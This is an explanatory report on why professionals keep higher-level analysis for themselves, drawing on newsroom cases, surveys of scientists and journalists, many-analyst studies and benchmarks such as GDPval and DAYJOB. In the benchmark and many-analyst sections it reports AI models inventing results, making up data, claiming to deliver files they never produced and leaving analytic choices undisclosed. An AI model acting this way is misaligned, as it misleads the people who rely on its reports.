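# Why experts hesitate to delegate higher-level analysis to AI

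## What does it mean to delegate analysis to an AI?

Delegating a task to an AI means handing over both the work and the decisions made in doing it. Researchers, journalists, doctors, lawyers and financial analysts use AI for parts of their work, such as searching, transcribing, summarising and writing code, but many still frame the questions, weigh the evidence and draw the conclusions themselves.

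An investigative reporter might receive 5,000 leaked documents from a construction company: scanned contracts, emails in two languages, bank statements and a few recorded calls. To make the material searchable, she transcribes the calls, converts the scans and translates the emails. Then she removes duplicates and pulls names, dates and sums into a spreadsheet. After a week of searching, she notices that the company paid a small consultancy shortly before it won several public contracts. The work then changes, because she has to judge whether such payments are unusual in the trade, whether the documents are genuine and complete, how far to believe a former employee with a grudge, and what innocent explanation would fit the records. Finally she decides what the story is, which could be bribery, lax procurement rules or nothing she can publish.

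The transcription and the spreadsheet are routine work because they follow a known procedure and a good result is easy to recognise. The decisions about payments, witnesses and the story are higher-level analysis, which means deciding what the question is, how to weigh the evidence, what it means and what to conclude. Searching can be either kind of work. Looking up a name is routine, but "find anything suspicious" is not, because someone has to decide what counts as suspicious.

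Newsrooms already divide work along these lines. WAN-IFRA's *Divining data* (2025) describes how The New York Times used AI to transcribe more than 500 hours of leaked video from an election interference group. The transcripts ran to 5 million words, too many to read in the time available, and the Times relied on two reporters who had covered threats to elections for a combined 18 years. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation's review of 44 studies, *AI Applications in Investigative Journalism*, finds AI useful for extracting, matching and cleaning data and for locating leads in large collections. It treats source-building, fieldwork and contextual judgement as human work, partly because investigations often depend on facts that nobody has yet put into digital form.

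### Advice, delegation and agents

If the reporter asks a chatbot whether payments to a consultant before a tender look unusual, then makes up her own mind, she has taken advice. If she instead tells an AI to go through the files and bring back the three strongest cases of wrongdoing, and works from that list, she has delegated the analysis. The AI has decided what counts as wrongdoing, what makes a case strong and which documents to leave out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, adds that delegation not only divides a job into parts but also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome.

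Whether a person has delegated analysis to an AI depends as much on what she does with the output as on what she asked for. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) defines delegation as adopting an AI's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with little checking or comparison. By that definition, a reporter who asks for advice and pastes the answer into her draft has delegated, even if she didn't mean to.

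The distinction matters more in practice now that many AI systems are agents, which plan and carry out many steps towards a goal using tools such as search and code. An agent chooses its own next step, which a chatbot that answers one question leaves to the person. People also tend to give agents loose instructions, and *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that interpreting these instructions gives agents discretion over how they do a task.

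Automation means the AI does a task for a person, and augmentation means the AI works on the task with them. A project usually involves both.

The New York Times's Epstein Files Engine is an example of an agent used for augmentation. On January 30, 2026, the US Department of Justice released about three million pages of records on the financier Jeffrey Epstein, and ten days later Times reporters could ask questions about them through the agent. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent turned a question in plain English into database queries over the release, the newspaper's own archive and a feed of other outlets' headlines, then compiled the results into a report with citations. The reporter checked the cited pages against the originals and did further reporting. Most leads failed verification, and the Times warned its staff not to trust any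 statistical claim the agent made. By mid-June, more than 100 journalists had asked 4,500 questions, and at least 20 of roughly 60 targeted reports had contributed to published articles.

### Why a judgement is different from a procedure

The reporter can check a transcript by playing any minute of the recording, and a second listener will nearly always agree with her about what was said. Tomašev and colleagues call this property verifiability. They give open-ended research as an example of a task that lacks it, and think such research needs either a highly trusted delegate or expensive, labour-intensive oversight.

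A second competent person may well disagree with a judgement. In a 2018 study, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same data and asked whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Their estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to almost three times the odds. The teams had made different but reasonable choices about which factors to adjust for and which statistical model to use.

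Like human teams, AI analysts reach different results from the same data. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), Bertran, Fogliato and Wu ran about 5,000 analyses with four AI models from 2025. In each run, the model received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and made every other choice without human oversight. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results. Even among the runs that passed, analyses of a dataset on television news and political views found effects in opposite directions. Better models would probably not eliminate this variation, since competent human teams' results vary too.

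So a person who delegates an analysis receives one of many defensible results, and the write-up may not reveal which decisions could have led to a different one. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) compared the decisions in the computer code with those in the written reports for 204 AI analyses and 19 human analyses of the red-card data. The AI reports disclosed about 64% of the decisions, and some 7–9% were present in the code but mentioned nowhere. The human reports disclosed only about 53%, which suggests that incomplete disclosure is not unique to AI, although the study covers only one dataset and one AI model.

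Delegating to anybody therefore involves hidden choices, as when an editor hands a file to a junior colleague. Two things look different with AI, and the first is the range of options considered. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compared two coding agents with the human teams in another many-analyst study and found 32 analytic decisions that some humans had made and neither agent ever did. A reader of the agents' work would have seen no sign that those options existed.

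The person asking can also easily tilt the answer. Bertran and colleagues varied the instructions, from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging a search for supporting results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between those extremes, depending on the dataset, and the auditor narrowed the gap without closing it. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports a stronger effect of belief alone, with agents that held opposing prior beliefs often reaching opposing conclusions from the same data. How much a user's expectations affect the result is thus unsettled, but a reporter who types "find evidence that the minister took bribes" is giving an instruction close to the one that moved results most.

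Steps that look purely procedural can also involve judgement. The Epstein Files Engine filtered out duplicate pages so that reporters could concentrate on new material. Its developers scored each page's similarity to its closest match and set the cut-off by hand. That cut-off flagged about 630,000 of 2.7 million pages. When Nguyen and colleagues later checked a sample, they estimated that only 28% of the flagged pages were true duplicates. Some of the rest were copies of the same page with different redactions, so a name blacked out in one copy can be visible in the other. The cut-off was defensible in a breaking story, because it caught an estimated 86% of the real duplicates. But reporters who relied on the filter to find new material were accepting the developers' definition of "new", probably without knowing it.

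Relevance filters work similarly. In an investigation of doctors' sexual misconduct that CNTI cites as a success, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution started with over 100,000 documents from regulators and used machine learning to pick out roughly 6,000 probable cases. Anyone who reads only those 6,000 is relying on the filter to have excluded the others correctly.

### What makes people willing to hand a task over

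*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) proposes a framework for "delegability", or how far people want AI involved in a task. The framework has four factors, each with several components that a survey can measure.

| Factor | Components | What it means for the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Intrinsic motivation; goals (wanting to master the task as well as finish it); utility (how valuable the task seems) | Whether she wants to do this step herself |
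| Difficulty | Social skills, creativity, effort and expertise required; confidence in human ability | What the step demands, and whether she can meet it |
| Risk | Accountability; uncertainty; impact of failure | What happens if the step goes wrong, and who takes the blame |
| Trust | Machine ability; interpretability (the need to understand the AI's reasons); value alignment (whether the AI will protect her interests) | Whether she expects the AI to do it well and on her terms |

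They expected people to delegate what they find hard and to keep what they care about. Risk, in their account, is what makes trust necessary in the first place. They also set out four degrees of delegation:

1. The person does the task alone.
2. The person leads and the AI helps, for instance when the person gets stuck.
3. The AI leads and asks the person for suggestions or confirmation.
4. The AI decides and acts without human involvement once it has the task.

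To test the framework, they wrote descriptions of 100 tasks, from brushing one's teeth to diagnosing cancer, and showed them to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant rated one task and chose one of the four degrees for it. After data cleaning, 992 responses remained, about ten per task. The most common choice was the second degree, in which the person leads. No task had an average preference for full automation.

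Trust correlated most strongly with these preferences. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, belief in the machine's ability correlated with willingness to delegate at 0.52 in one version of the survey and 0.59 in the other. Trust that the AI would act in the person's interests came next, at 0.48 and 0.52. People were less willing to delegate tasks that needed social skills or creativity. After correction for the number of tests, neither the need for explanations nor any component of risk or motivation correlated significantly with willingness to delegate.

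Motivation still seemed to matter in some cases. Respondents rated reading bedtime stories to their child 1.8 on the four-point scale and scheduling an important business meeting 3, although they thought the machine was almost equally able to do both.

The survey is useful only as a historical baseline, because it predates today's chatbots and agents and its respondents were not practising experts. The version called the "expert survey" also used crowdworkers, who were asked to imagine a qualified person doing the task, so nobody was deciding whether to delegate their own professional judgement. The link between trust and delegation is less informative than it looks, because each person rated trust and chose a degree of delegation in the same short questionnaire, and believing that a machine can do a task reliably is already close to being willing to let it.

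However, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) again found greater trust among people who wanted more automation. Practice has changed somewhat since 2019. In Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, 20% of respondents reported that AI now handles at least one task they used to pass to a coworker or contractor, but AI rarely did most or all of a task.

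### How much human involvement a step needs

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) introduces a newer measure, the Human Agency Scale, for a survey of US workers. The scale's five levels run from the AI working alone to a person being essential throughout. The paper does not rate the reporter's job, so the right-hand column is an illustration.

| Level | Human involvement | The reporter's steps |
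|---|---|---|
| H1 | The AI handles the task entirely on its own | Transcribing clear recordings, converting scans to text |
| H2 | The AI needs minimal human input to perform at its best | Extracting names, dates and sums once she has chosen the fields |
| H3 | Person and AI are equal partners and do better together than either alone | Searching for leads and patterns |
| H4 | The AI needs human input to complete the task successfully | Judging whether a document is genuine, testing innocent explanations |
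| H5 | The AI cannot function without continuous human involvement | Winning over a source, deciding what the story is |

Levels H1 and H2 suit automation, and H3 to H5 suit augmentation. A higher level is not a better one, because there is no benefit in having a person work on a transcript that software gets right. The placements can also change. Transcribing a crackling recording in a rare dialect belongs further down the table, and some steps would move up if AI became more capable.

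But a single level cannot fully represent a handover. Wheeler and colleagues describe delegation as a combination of execution, collaboration, leadership and authority, which can vary separately. The reporter might let an agent do nearly all of the search but decide alone what to publish. She might keep that decision even if an AI would make it well. The scale measures how much help the AI needs, and she may have other reasons for refusing.

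Professionals say they keep such decisions for themselves because AI makes errors on expert tasks, its output takes effort to check, and the tools do not fit the way they work. They also say that they want to stay in control and that they are responsible for the result.

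## Which tasks do experts hand over, and which do they keep?

Experts in several professions use AI most for finding, transcribing and rewording material, and less for designing studies, checking facts and interpreting results. Many of them, however, also use AI on the central parts of their work.

Most of the evidence comes from surveys. Some measure how people feel about using AI for a task, and others measure whether they use it at all. Neither kind shows whether the person or the AI made the decisions. A biologist who says she uses AI for data analysis may have asked it to fix one line of code, or she may have accepted its conclusions.

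### Researchers

In May and June 2025, the journal Nature surveyed 3,785 PhD students in science, engineering and medicine from 107 countries. It asked them how comfortable they were with using AI tools for each of five research activities. In *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, Angelini and Lyrvall (2026) sorted the students into groups by their answers.

They used latent class analysis, which assumes that respondents belong to a few hidden groups, each with a typical pattern of answers. The method estimates each group's size and pattern from the data. The analyst starts with a few groups and adds more until another one no longer improves a score that balances close fit against complexity and overlap between groups.

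Four groups gave the best score:

- "Division of labour" (44%): fairly comfortable with AI for tracking and summarising literature, less so for writing papers, analysing data and designing experiments.
- "Status quo" (34%): uncomfortable with AI for all five activities, though less strongly for the two that involve literature.
- "All-purpose" (16%): comfortable with AI for all five.
- "Undecided" (7%): mostly answered "don't know".

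The table combines the "very" and "somewhat" answers. The remaining students chose "neither" or "don't know".

| Activity | All students: comfortable | All students: uncomfortable | "Division of labour" group: comfortable | "Division of labour" group: uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising literature | 52% | 31% | 60% | 17% |
| Tracking literature | 43% | 35% | 48% | 25% |
| Designing experiments | 30% | 45% | 36% | 33% |
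| Writing a research article | 31% | 50% | 33% | 42% |
| Collecting and analysing data | 29% | 50% | 33% | 40% |

The answers show a less sharp boundary than the name "division of labour" suggests. Angelini and Lyrvall say this group resists AI in writing, data analysis and experimental design, but the group is almost evenly split on experimental design. The most accepted task, summarising a body of research, is not purely routine either, because it requires deciding which findings matter.

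Discomfort doesn't always keep people from using AI. Only 16% of the students said they never used it in their research, so many of the 34% who were broadly uncomfortable must have used it anyway. Students in their first two years were no more accepting of AI than those further on, which counts against the idea that people who start a PhD with these tools will take them for granted. The students volunteered for the survey, so these percentages may not hold for PhD students in general.

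Established researchers seem to rank tasks in a similar order. *Elsevier reports*, an article from Eindhoven University of Technology's news site Cursor, describes a survey of 3,200 researchers by the academic publisher Elsevier. In it, 61% used AI mainly to find recent research, 51% found it useful for collecting and summarising literature, and 41% found it useful for preparing grant applications. The researchers preferred to do the more creative work themselves.

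The Nature question doesn't show why students were uncomfortable. They may have doubted that AI was reliable, had little experience with it, or felt they should do the work themselves. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, looked for reasons by having an AI interviewer talk to 125 scientists for 10 to 15 minutes each. The scientists mostly used AI to review literature, write code and draft papers, and didn't use it to form hypotheses or run experiments. Trust and reliability were the main barrier in 79% of the interviews, and the technical limits of AI came up in 27%.

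Yet 91% of the scientists wanted more help from AI in their research. About a third had mainly writing in mind, but most wanted support throughout, including new hypotheses, critiques of their experimental designs and help running analyses. Most were keeping these tasks until they could trust a tool with them, though some thought AI had no place in them, such as a bioengineer who called experimentation and research "inherently up to me".

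Anthropic recruited the scientists through platforms for online paid work, so they may be more used to AI than their colleagues are. The scientists also knew that an AI was interviewing them about AI. Both factors could have inflated the 91%, but it's less obvious why either would inflate complaints about reliability.

### Journalists

Journalists most commonly use AI for work that is close to routine. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* reports a survey of a broadly representative sample of 1,004 UK journalists, conducted between August and November 2024. Respondents said how often they used AI for each of 31 tasks. Over half (56%) used it for at least one task every week, and 16% had never used it for any.

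| Task | Share of UK journalists using AI for it at least monthly |
|---|---|
| Transcription and captioning | 49% |
| Translation | 33% |
| Grammar checking and copy-editing | 30% |
| Story research | 22% |
| Generating ideas | 16% |
| Generating parts of articles, such as headlines | 16% |
| Fact-checking, verification and assessing sources | 12% |
| Writing first drafts of articles | 10% |
| Generating still images | 6% |
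| Generating video | 2% |

The Reuters Institute suggests that AI's errors matter less in transcription, translation and copy-editing than in checking facts or reporting breaking news. The difference in AI use between these tasks may be larger than the table shows, because the percentages cover all journalists, including those who never do a given task. Nearly every reporter checks facts but many never translate anything, so the 33% figure for translation understates AI use among those who do the task more than the 12% figure for fact-checking does.

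More than a fifth of journalists used AI for story research every month, and about one in eight used it to verify facts or assess sources. These figures count every kind of AI, including simple rule-based automation, so they don't show how many journalists used a chatbot for these tasks.

Asked about journalism as a whole, 62% of the journalists saw AI as a large or very large threat and 15% as a large or very large opportunity. More than half were extremely concerned about its effect on accuracy (57%), public trust (60%) and originality (54%). Those who used AI every day were almost evenly split, with 45% seeing a large opportunity and 48% a large threat. Using AI may have eased their worries, or less worried journalists may have taken it up first. We can't tell which from a single survey.

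Employers also influence which tasks are handed over, and they don't always divide the work as this survey's respondents did. The Reuters Institute notes that the BBC's guidelines allow more room for AI that supplies information, insight or analysis to help with production than for AI that creates content for publication. Under such guidelines, a reporter can more easily ask an AI what a set of documents might mean than publish a paragraph it wrote, although interpreting the documents matters more.

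*The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), a study of four newsrooms during Norway's 2025 parliamentary election, describes a policy at the newspaper VG that required journalists to run any new idea through an AI service before discussing it with a colleague. During the election, 60% of VG's journalists used AI, the highest level it had recorded. Trying out an idea on an AI is a way of asking for advice, so the policy brought AI into editorial judgement without requiring journalists to delegate that judgement.

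### Other occupations

The broadest survey of tasks is WORKBank, a database that Shao and colleagues built between January and May 2025. It covers 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. The 1,500 workers surveyed rated only tasks from their own jobs that they knew well. They first considered whether they enjoyed the task and whether automation might threaten their job. They then rated, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"), how much they would want an AI to do the task for them if it could do it completely.

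The average rating was above 3 ("moderately") for 46.1% of the tasks. Strong feelings were rare, with about 7% of tasks averaging 4 or more and 6% averaging 2 or less. When people favoured automation, their most common reason was that it would free their time for more valuable work (69% of cases).

Workers also used the Human Agency Scale to rate how much human involvement each task needed. In 45.2% of occupations, the most common choice was the middle level, an equal partnership. Fifty-two AI specialists, all researchers or developers of agents, rated the same tasks by what AI could handle. According to Wheeler and colleagues' summary, workers wanted more human involvement in nearly half of the tasks than the specialists considered technically necessary.

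At least part of this gap is a disagreement about facts rather than a wish for more control than the work requires, because workers were asked to judge "how much collaboration between you and the AI system would be needed" to do the task effectively. The specialists knew more about AI, but the workers knew more about what their jobs involve. The specialists' ratings are also a rough guide to what is necessary, since they agreed with each other only moderately (about 0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

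Workers who explained their doubts gave reasons much like the scientists'. Asked an open question about using AI in their daily work, 28% expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45% did not trust AI's accuracy, capability or reliability, and 23% feared losing their jobs. Another 16% said AI lacked human qualities, and some of them wanted to keep creative control or the power to make decisions.

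*Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians* (2026), a survey of 44 clinicians, suggests a similar pattern in medicine. In the previous six months, 43 of them had used AI for at least one work task. Their most common clinical uses were drafting patient notes and transcribing visits. In research, 59% used AI to search for or summarise literature, but most did not use it for any other research task. With so few respondents, the percentages are approximate.

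### Core tasks that experts share with AI

The best evidence against a neat division between the tasks experts hand over and those they keep comes from a German survey. In June 2024, the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society, two large research organisations, invited all their employees to take part, and 6,215 researchers completed it. Chugunova, Harhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Who uses AI in research, and for what?*, found that the researchers often used AI for "primary and creative tasks". According to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2025), the most common uses included testing ideas, writing code and drafting papers, and researchers used AI at every stage of their work.

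This sample is broadly representative of the two organisations, which makes it stronger evidence than a survey of volunteers. The question was weaker because it didn't measure how often researchers used AI for each purpose. They ticked every purpose that applied, so someone who had once asked a chatbot to find holes in an idea could tick the same box as someone who did so every morning. The results show that researchers were using AI for core research tasks by mid-2024, but not that they had handed over any decisions in those tasks.

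That helps reconcile the German survey with the PhD students' answers. A researcher can ask an AI to criticise her hypothesis, count this as using AI for a core task, and still be uncomfortable with the AI designing the experiment.

The German researchers also used AI more for the tasks that took most of their time, and half of them said they used it to work faster. So whether they hand over a task may depend on how long it takes as well as how central it is. In Horizons' *It’s difficult for AI to achieve a high degree of precision*, Chugunova divides the researchers into managers, analysts and "doers", and says the doers were the most sceptical because AI offers little to people who do manual, technical work. Some tasks stay with people because a chatbot can't help with them, and surveys that only measure use will count those tasks as kept.

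### Reported and observed use

People may not use AI the way they say they do. Besides the scientists, Anthropic interviewed 1,000 people from the general workforce. Of these, 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmentation and 35% as automation. When Anthropic classified actual conversations with Claude, it counted 47% as augmentation and 49% as automation, and could not classify the rest.

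Anthropic offers five possible explanations:

1. The people interviewed may differ from Claude's users.
2. Conversations may look more automated than the work is, because people revise the output after the chat ends.
3. People may use other companies' AI products for some tasks.
4. People may describe their own habits inaccurately.
5. Professionals may experience their use as more collaborative than the conversations show.

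The two sets of figures also count different things. The interview figures are shares of people, grouped by the main role AI plays for them, while the Claude figures are shares of tasks. Someone who mostly works alongside AI could truthfully call its main role augmentation and still have it complete many small tasks, such as reformatting a table. The gap would be meaningful only if both figures measured the same thing for the same people.

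The first explanation has some support. Shao and colleagues compared WORKBank with records of Claude use from December 2024 and January 2025, and found that the ten occupations most eager for automation accounted for only 1.26% of use. Claude's users at that time therefore did not represent the workforce well.

But Anthropic's interviews with 125 creative professionals suggest that self-perception also plays a part. All of them said they wanted to stay in control of their work, and many then described moments when the AI had made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". Because the same people said both things in the same interview, differences between samples can't explain the contradiction. It is uncertain whether scientists and reporters also let AI make decisions they mean to keep, but their own account of which decisions they keep is weak evidence that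 they do.

The UK journalists reported less AI use when asked one general question than when they went through the list of 31 tasks, probably because the list reminded them of uses they had forgotten. Surveys that ask only a general question may therefore undercount AI use.

### What newer studies add

The Reuters Institute survey, WORKBank, the German survey, the Nature survey and Anthropic's interviews all predate the AI models of 2026. Their ranking of tasks may still hold, but the levels of use and trust they report are probably out of date. Studies published since then mostly track use, so they can't show directly whether experts have become more comfortable.

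*Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in its summary of the study, *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), put reading and learning at 28% and writing and communication at 27%.

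68% of the scientists also used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, which is close to deciding what the question is. In the messages about ideas, scientists brought a specific question about 35% of the time, asked ChatGPT to improve an existing idea 36% of the time, and asked it to propose the research question 23% of the time. Scientists therefore supplied the starting point in most of these messages, but Liao and colleagues found that scientists often asked AI what to investigate when exploring new directions. Message counts also understate the importance of such requests, because one suggestion that sets the course of a project can matter more than a hundred grammar corrections.

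More than a quarter of the scientists used AI to assess manuscripts, according to 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a news report in China Science Daily. This is higher-level analysis because it involves weighing another scientist's evidence. Elisabeth Bik, a research-integrity consultant, called this use somewhat worrying because many journals restrict or forbid AI in peer review. How much of the judgement the AI supplied is unknown, because OpenAI sorted the messages with automated tools and nobody read them.

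On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checks or changes. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. This is consistent with supervising AI more closely when judgement is involved, though they may also have been getting worse answers. The scientists could also have checked answers outside the chat, so the lack of a follow-up doesn't necessarily mean they accepted an answer unchecked.

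The newer evidence is least consistent on data analysis. Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) describes a January 2026 report in which scientists and engineers used ChatGPT most for writing and communication, and least for analysis and calculations. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and a survey of more than 600 scientists, and lists general analysis among the main uses, alongside coding and preparing manuscripts. The two companies have different users and categories, and "analysis" can mean anything from running a standard test to deciding what a result means.

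A clearer sign of delegation is the use of agents that write and run the code for an analysis. In February and March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 1,260 social scientists for *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). While 81% had tried chatbots in their research, only 20% had adopted coding agents. Adoption was 39% among economists, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more*. Even these users may specify every test themselves and delegate only the programming, though the agent makes any choice they leave open.

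Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions. According to a summary in Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists used Claude most where it already performed well, and less on the problems they considered hardest. That fits the interviews, in which scientists wanted help with core research but did not trust the tools to provide it. If reliability is what holds them back, they should hand over more as the models improve, and any tasks they keep even when AI does them well must be kept for reasons other than accuracy.

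## How accurate is AI on expert analysis now?

AI now exceeds experts on some of the hardest problems. It helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name solved about 98% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The same models still make mistakes in professional work that a careful colleague would catch, so their limitation is uneven reliability rather than a general lack of ability.

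Because of this unevenness, benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) can seem to contradict one another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6% on the public tasks of the GDPval benchmark, according to Mercor's *OTS Held Out GDPval Leaderboard*. On another benchmark, DAYJOB, it passed 8.4% of its healthcare attempts and 11.3% of its finance attempts. Professionals wrote the tasks for both, but the benchmarks differ in how much information the request gives the AI and in what counts as success.

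### Comparing the AI's work with an expert's

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, financial analysis and journalism. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

The AI receives a detailed request, often with reference files, and produces a deliverable such as a report or spreadsheet. A second expert in the same occupation then compares it with one made by a human professional, without being told which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. The main score is the share of comparisons the AI wins or ties.

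In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues reported roughly 74% for the top model in their update for the ICLR 2026 conference, and in April 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5.

That was OpenAI's last comparison with experts before it changed measures. For its next models, released in July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) instead gave results for GDPval-AA, a version of the benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It ranks AI models against one another with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, on a scale that sets one DeepSeek model at 1600. Ratings like these track progress between models, but they don't show how an AI's memo would compare with a lawyer's.

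A score of 84.9% means that the AI's report beat or tied the human expert's in 84.9% of comparisons, not that 84.9% of its work was correct. An AI can win because the human's report had worse mistakes, or because its own was better laid out, since graders considered style and format as well as accuracy. Two experts agreed on the result only 71% of the time. Because ties count in the AI's favour, two equally good experts would each score above 50% against the other by the same measure.

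GDPval's larger limitation is that its requests describe the job in full. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that finding out what the task is often takes effort in real work, and GPT-5 did worse when they removed some of the context. Whoever writes such a request has already framed the question, which is one of the parts of analysis that experts most often keep for themselves.

Scores on the public tasks may also be too high. Mercor, a company that supplies experts and training data to AI developers, wrote additional tasks that it keeps private. Five models scored between 78.6% and 86.0% on the public tasks but only 57.8% to 65.3% on the private ones. Some models may have learned from the public tasks or from others very like them. The private tasks may also be harder, but difficulty alone doesn't easily explain why Claude Fable 5 had the lowest public score and the highest private one.

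### Requiring every part to be right

*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes 50 healthcare and 80 finance tasks, worded more like requests from a busy colleague. One request is a single sentence asking for a short write-up of a case for the next "M&M", a morbidity and mortality meeting, where doctors review cases that went badly. The agent has to work out what the document should contain from a folder of files, some of which are irrelevant, out of date or contradict one another.

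For each task, professionals wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria. Most are about substance, such as whether the work finds a particular figure, and some forbid a specific mistake. An AI judge opens the finished files, recalculates values where necessary and decides whether the work meets each criterion. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion.

| | GDPval, public tasks | DAYJOB, healthcare | DAYJOB, finance |
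|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a professional | 6.7 hours | 13.6 hours | 16.6 hours |
| Average length of the request | 337 words | 49 words | 81 words |
| Average number of input files | 1.2 | 19.8 | 25.7 |
| Grader | Human experts | AI model | AI model |
| What counts as success | At least as good as a human expert's work | Every criterion met | Every criterion met |
| Best score from the benchmark's makers | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 24.7% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 23.9% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

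The pass rule alone can turn good work into a low score. Suppose a task has 50 criteria and an AI has a 97% chance of meeting each one. On average it will miss one or two. If the misses are independent of one another, its chance of meeting all 50 is

0.97^50 ≈ 0.22

so it fails nearly four times out of five. At 99% per criterion it would pass about 61% of the time, and to pass nine times out of ten it would need about 99.8%.

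Claude Opus 5.5's real scores are close to 22%, but it probably doesn't meet 97% of the criteria on average. Misses are not independent, because one wrong number can break several criteria at once. Scores under looser rules give a better idea of how far its attempts fell short:

| Pass rule | Healthcare | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Every criterion met | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| At most one criterion missed | 37.8% | 32.9% |
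| At least 95% of criteria met | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| At least 90% of criteria met | 62.4% | 58.3% |

Some failures were narrow, but the best model missed more than a tenth of the criteria in roughly four out of ten attempts.

The figures for the 95% pass mark come from *Benchmarks*, the public leaderboard of Surge AI, the company that built DAYJOB. The lower pass mark, rather than a better model, appears to explain why they are about double the 24.7% and 23.9% in the paper. The leaderboard gives a 95% pass mark for its newer tax tasks, and the increases for the leading models match those that Finley and colleagues found when they lowered the pass mark to 95%.

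All criteria count equally, so an attempt can meet 95% of them and still miss the one finding that matters. A looser rule therefore isn't necessarily fairer, though the strict rule fails an attempt for a minor omission that a manager would fix in a minute.

Finley and colleagues don't give a pass rate for human professionals, who would also miss criteria on a list of 50. Without that rate, we can't tell how far the best model is behind them. The agents also couldn't ask questions, whereas a new employee given a one-line request would probably ask what it meant.

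Scores are rising quickly. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, had a strict pass rate of 8.4% in healthcare and 11.3% in finance. Opus 5.5, released in September, reached 24.7% and 23.9%. Most models are far behind the leader, though. The median pass rate across the 30 model configurations tested was 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance, so an expert's experience of AI depends heavily on which model her employer pays for.

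### Why the scores differ so much

AI can score low even when its work is compared with a person's. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, including architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's, which is nearly the same rule as GDPval's. When the index appeared in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, while Claude Opus 4.1 reached 47.6% on GDPval the same year. Since the rules are so similar, that gap must have come largely from the tasks. Newer models do substantially better, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

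Measured accuracy also depends on the scoring rule. The benchmark Agents' Last Exam covers professional work in 55 fields. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* reports that the leading agent in June 2026 passed 25.0% of tasks and had an average score of 43.0% on the same runs. A newspaper could accurately report from these results that AI fails three quarters of such tasks or that it does nearly half of the work. OpenAI has since published 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra. This looks like an average score, because OpenAI's figure for the June leader's model was 46.9%, much closer to 43.0% than to 25.0%.

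AI's results on tax work vary widely between benchmarks. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (September 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 answered research questions on US corporate tax with 77.64% accuracy. In Surge AI's tax benchmark, agents had to search clients' records for problems the clients might have missed. The best model passed 10.8% of its attempts, with a score of at least 95% needed to pass.

A newer model can even be better on one benchmark and worse on another. GPT-6 Astra passed 11.6% of its healthcare attempts on DAYJOB, against 1.6% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis (2026) rated it about 45 Elo points lower than Sol on GDPval-AA. Astra took about half as many steps per task on GDPval-AA, which may have hurt its work. A good score on one kind of assignment is therefore weak evidence about another, so an expert who wants to know whether AI can do her analysis has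 to try it on work like her own.

### How an analysis goes wrong

When GDPval's graders preferred the human's work, the most common reason was that the AI had not fully followed its instructions. Some models wrote that they would provide files and then did not, and all of them sometimes made up data or miscalculated. Several of DAYJOB's published failures would be much harder to notice than a missing file, which a person who knows what she asked for can spot quickly.

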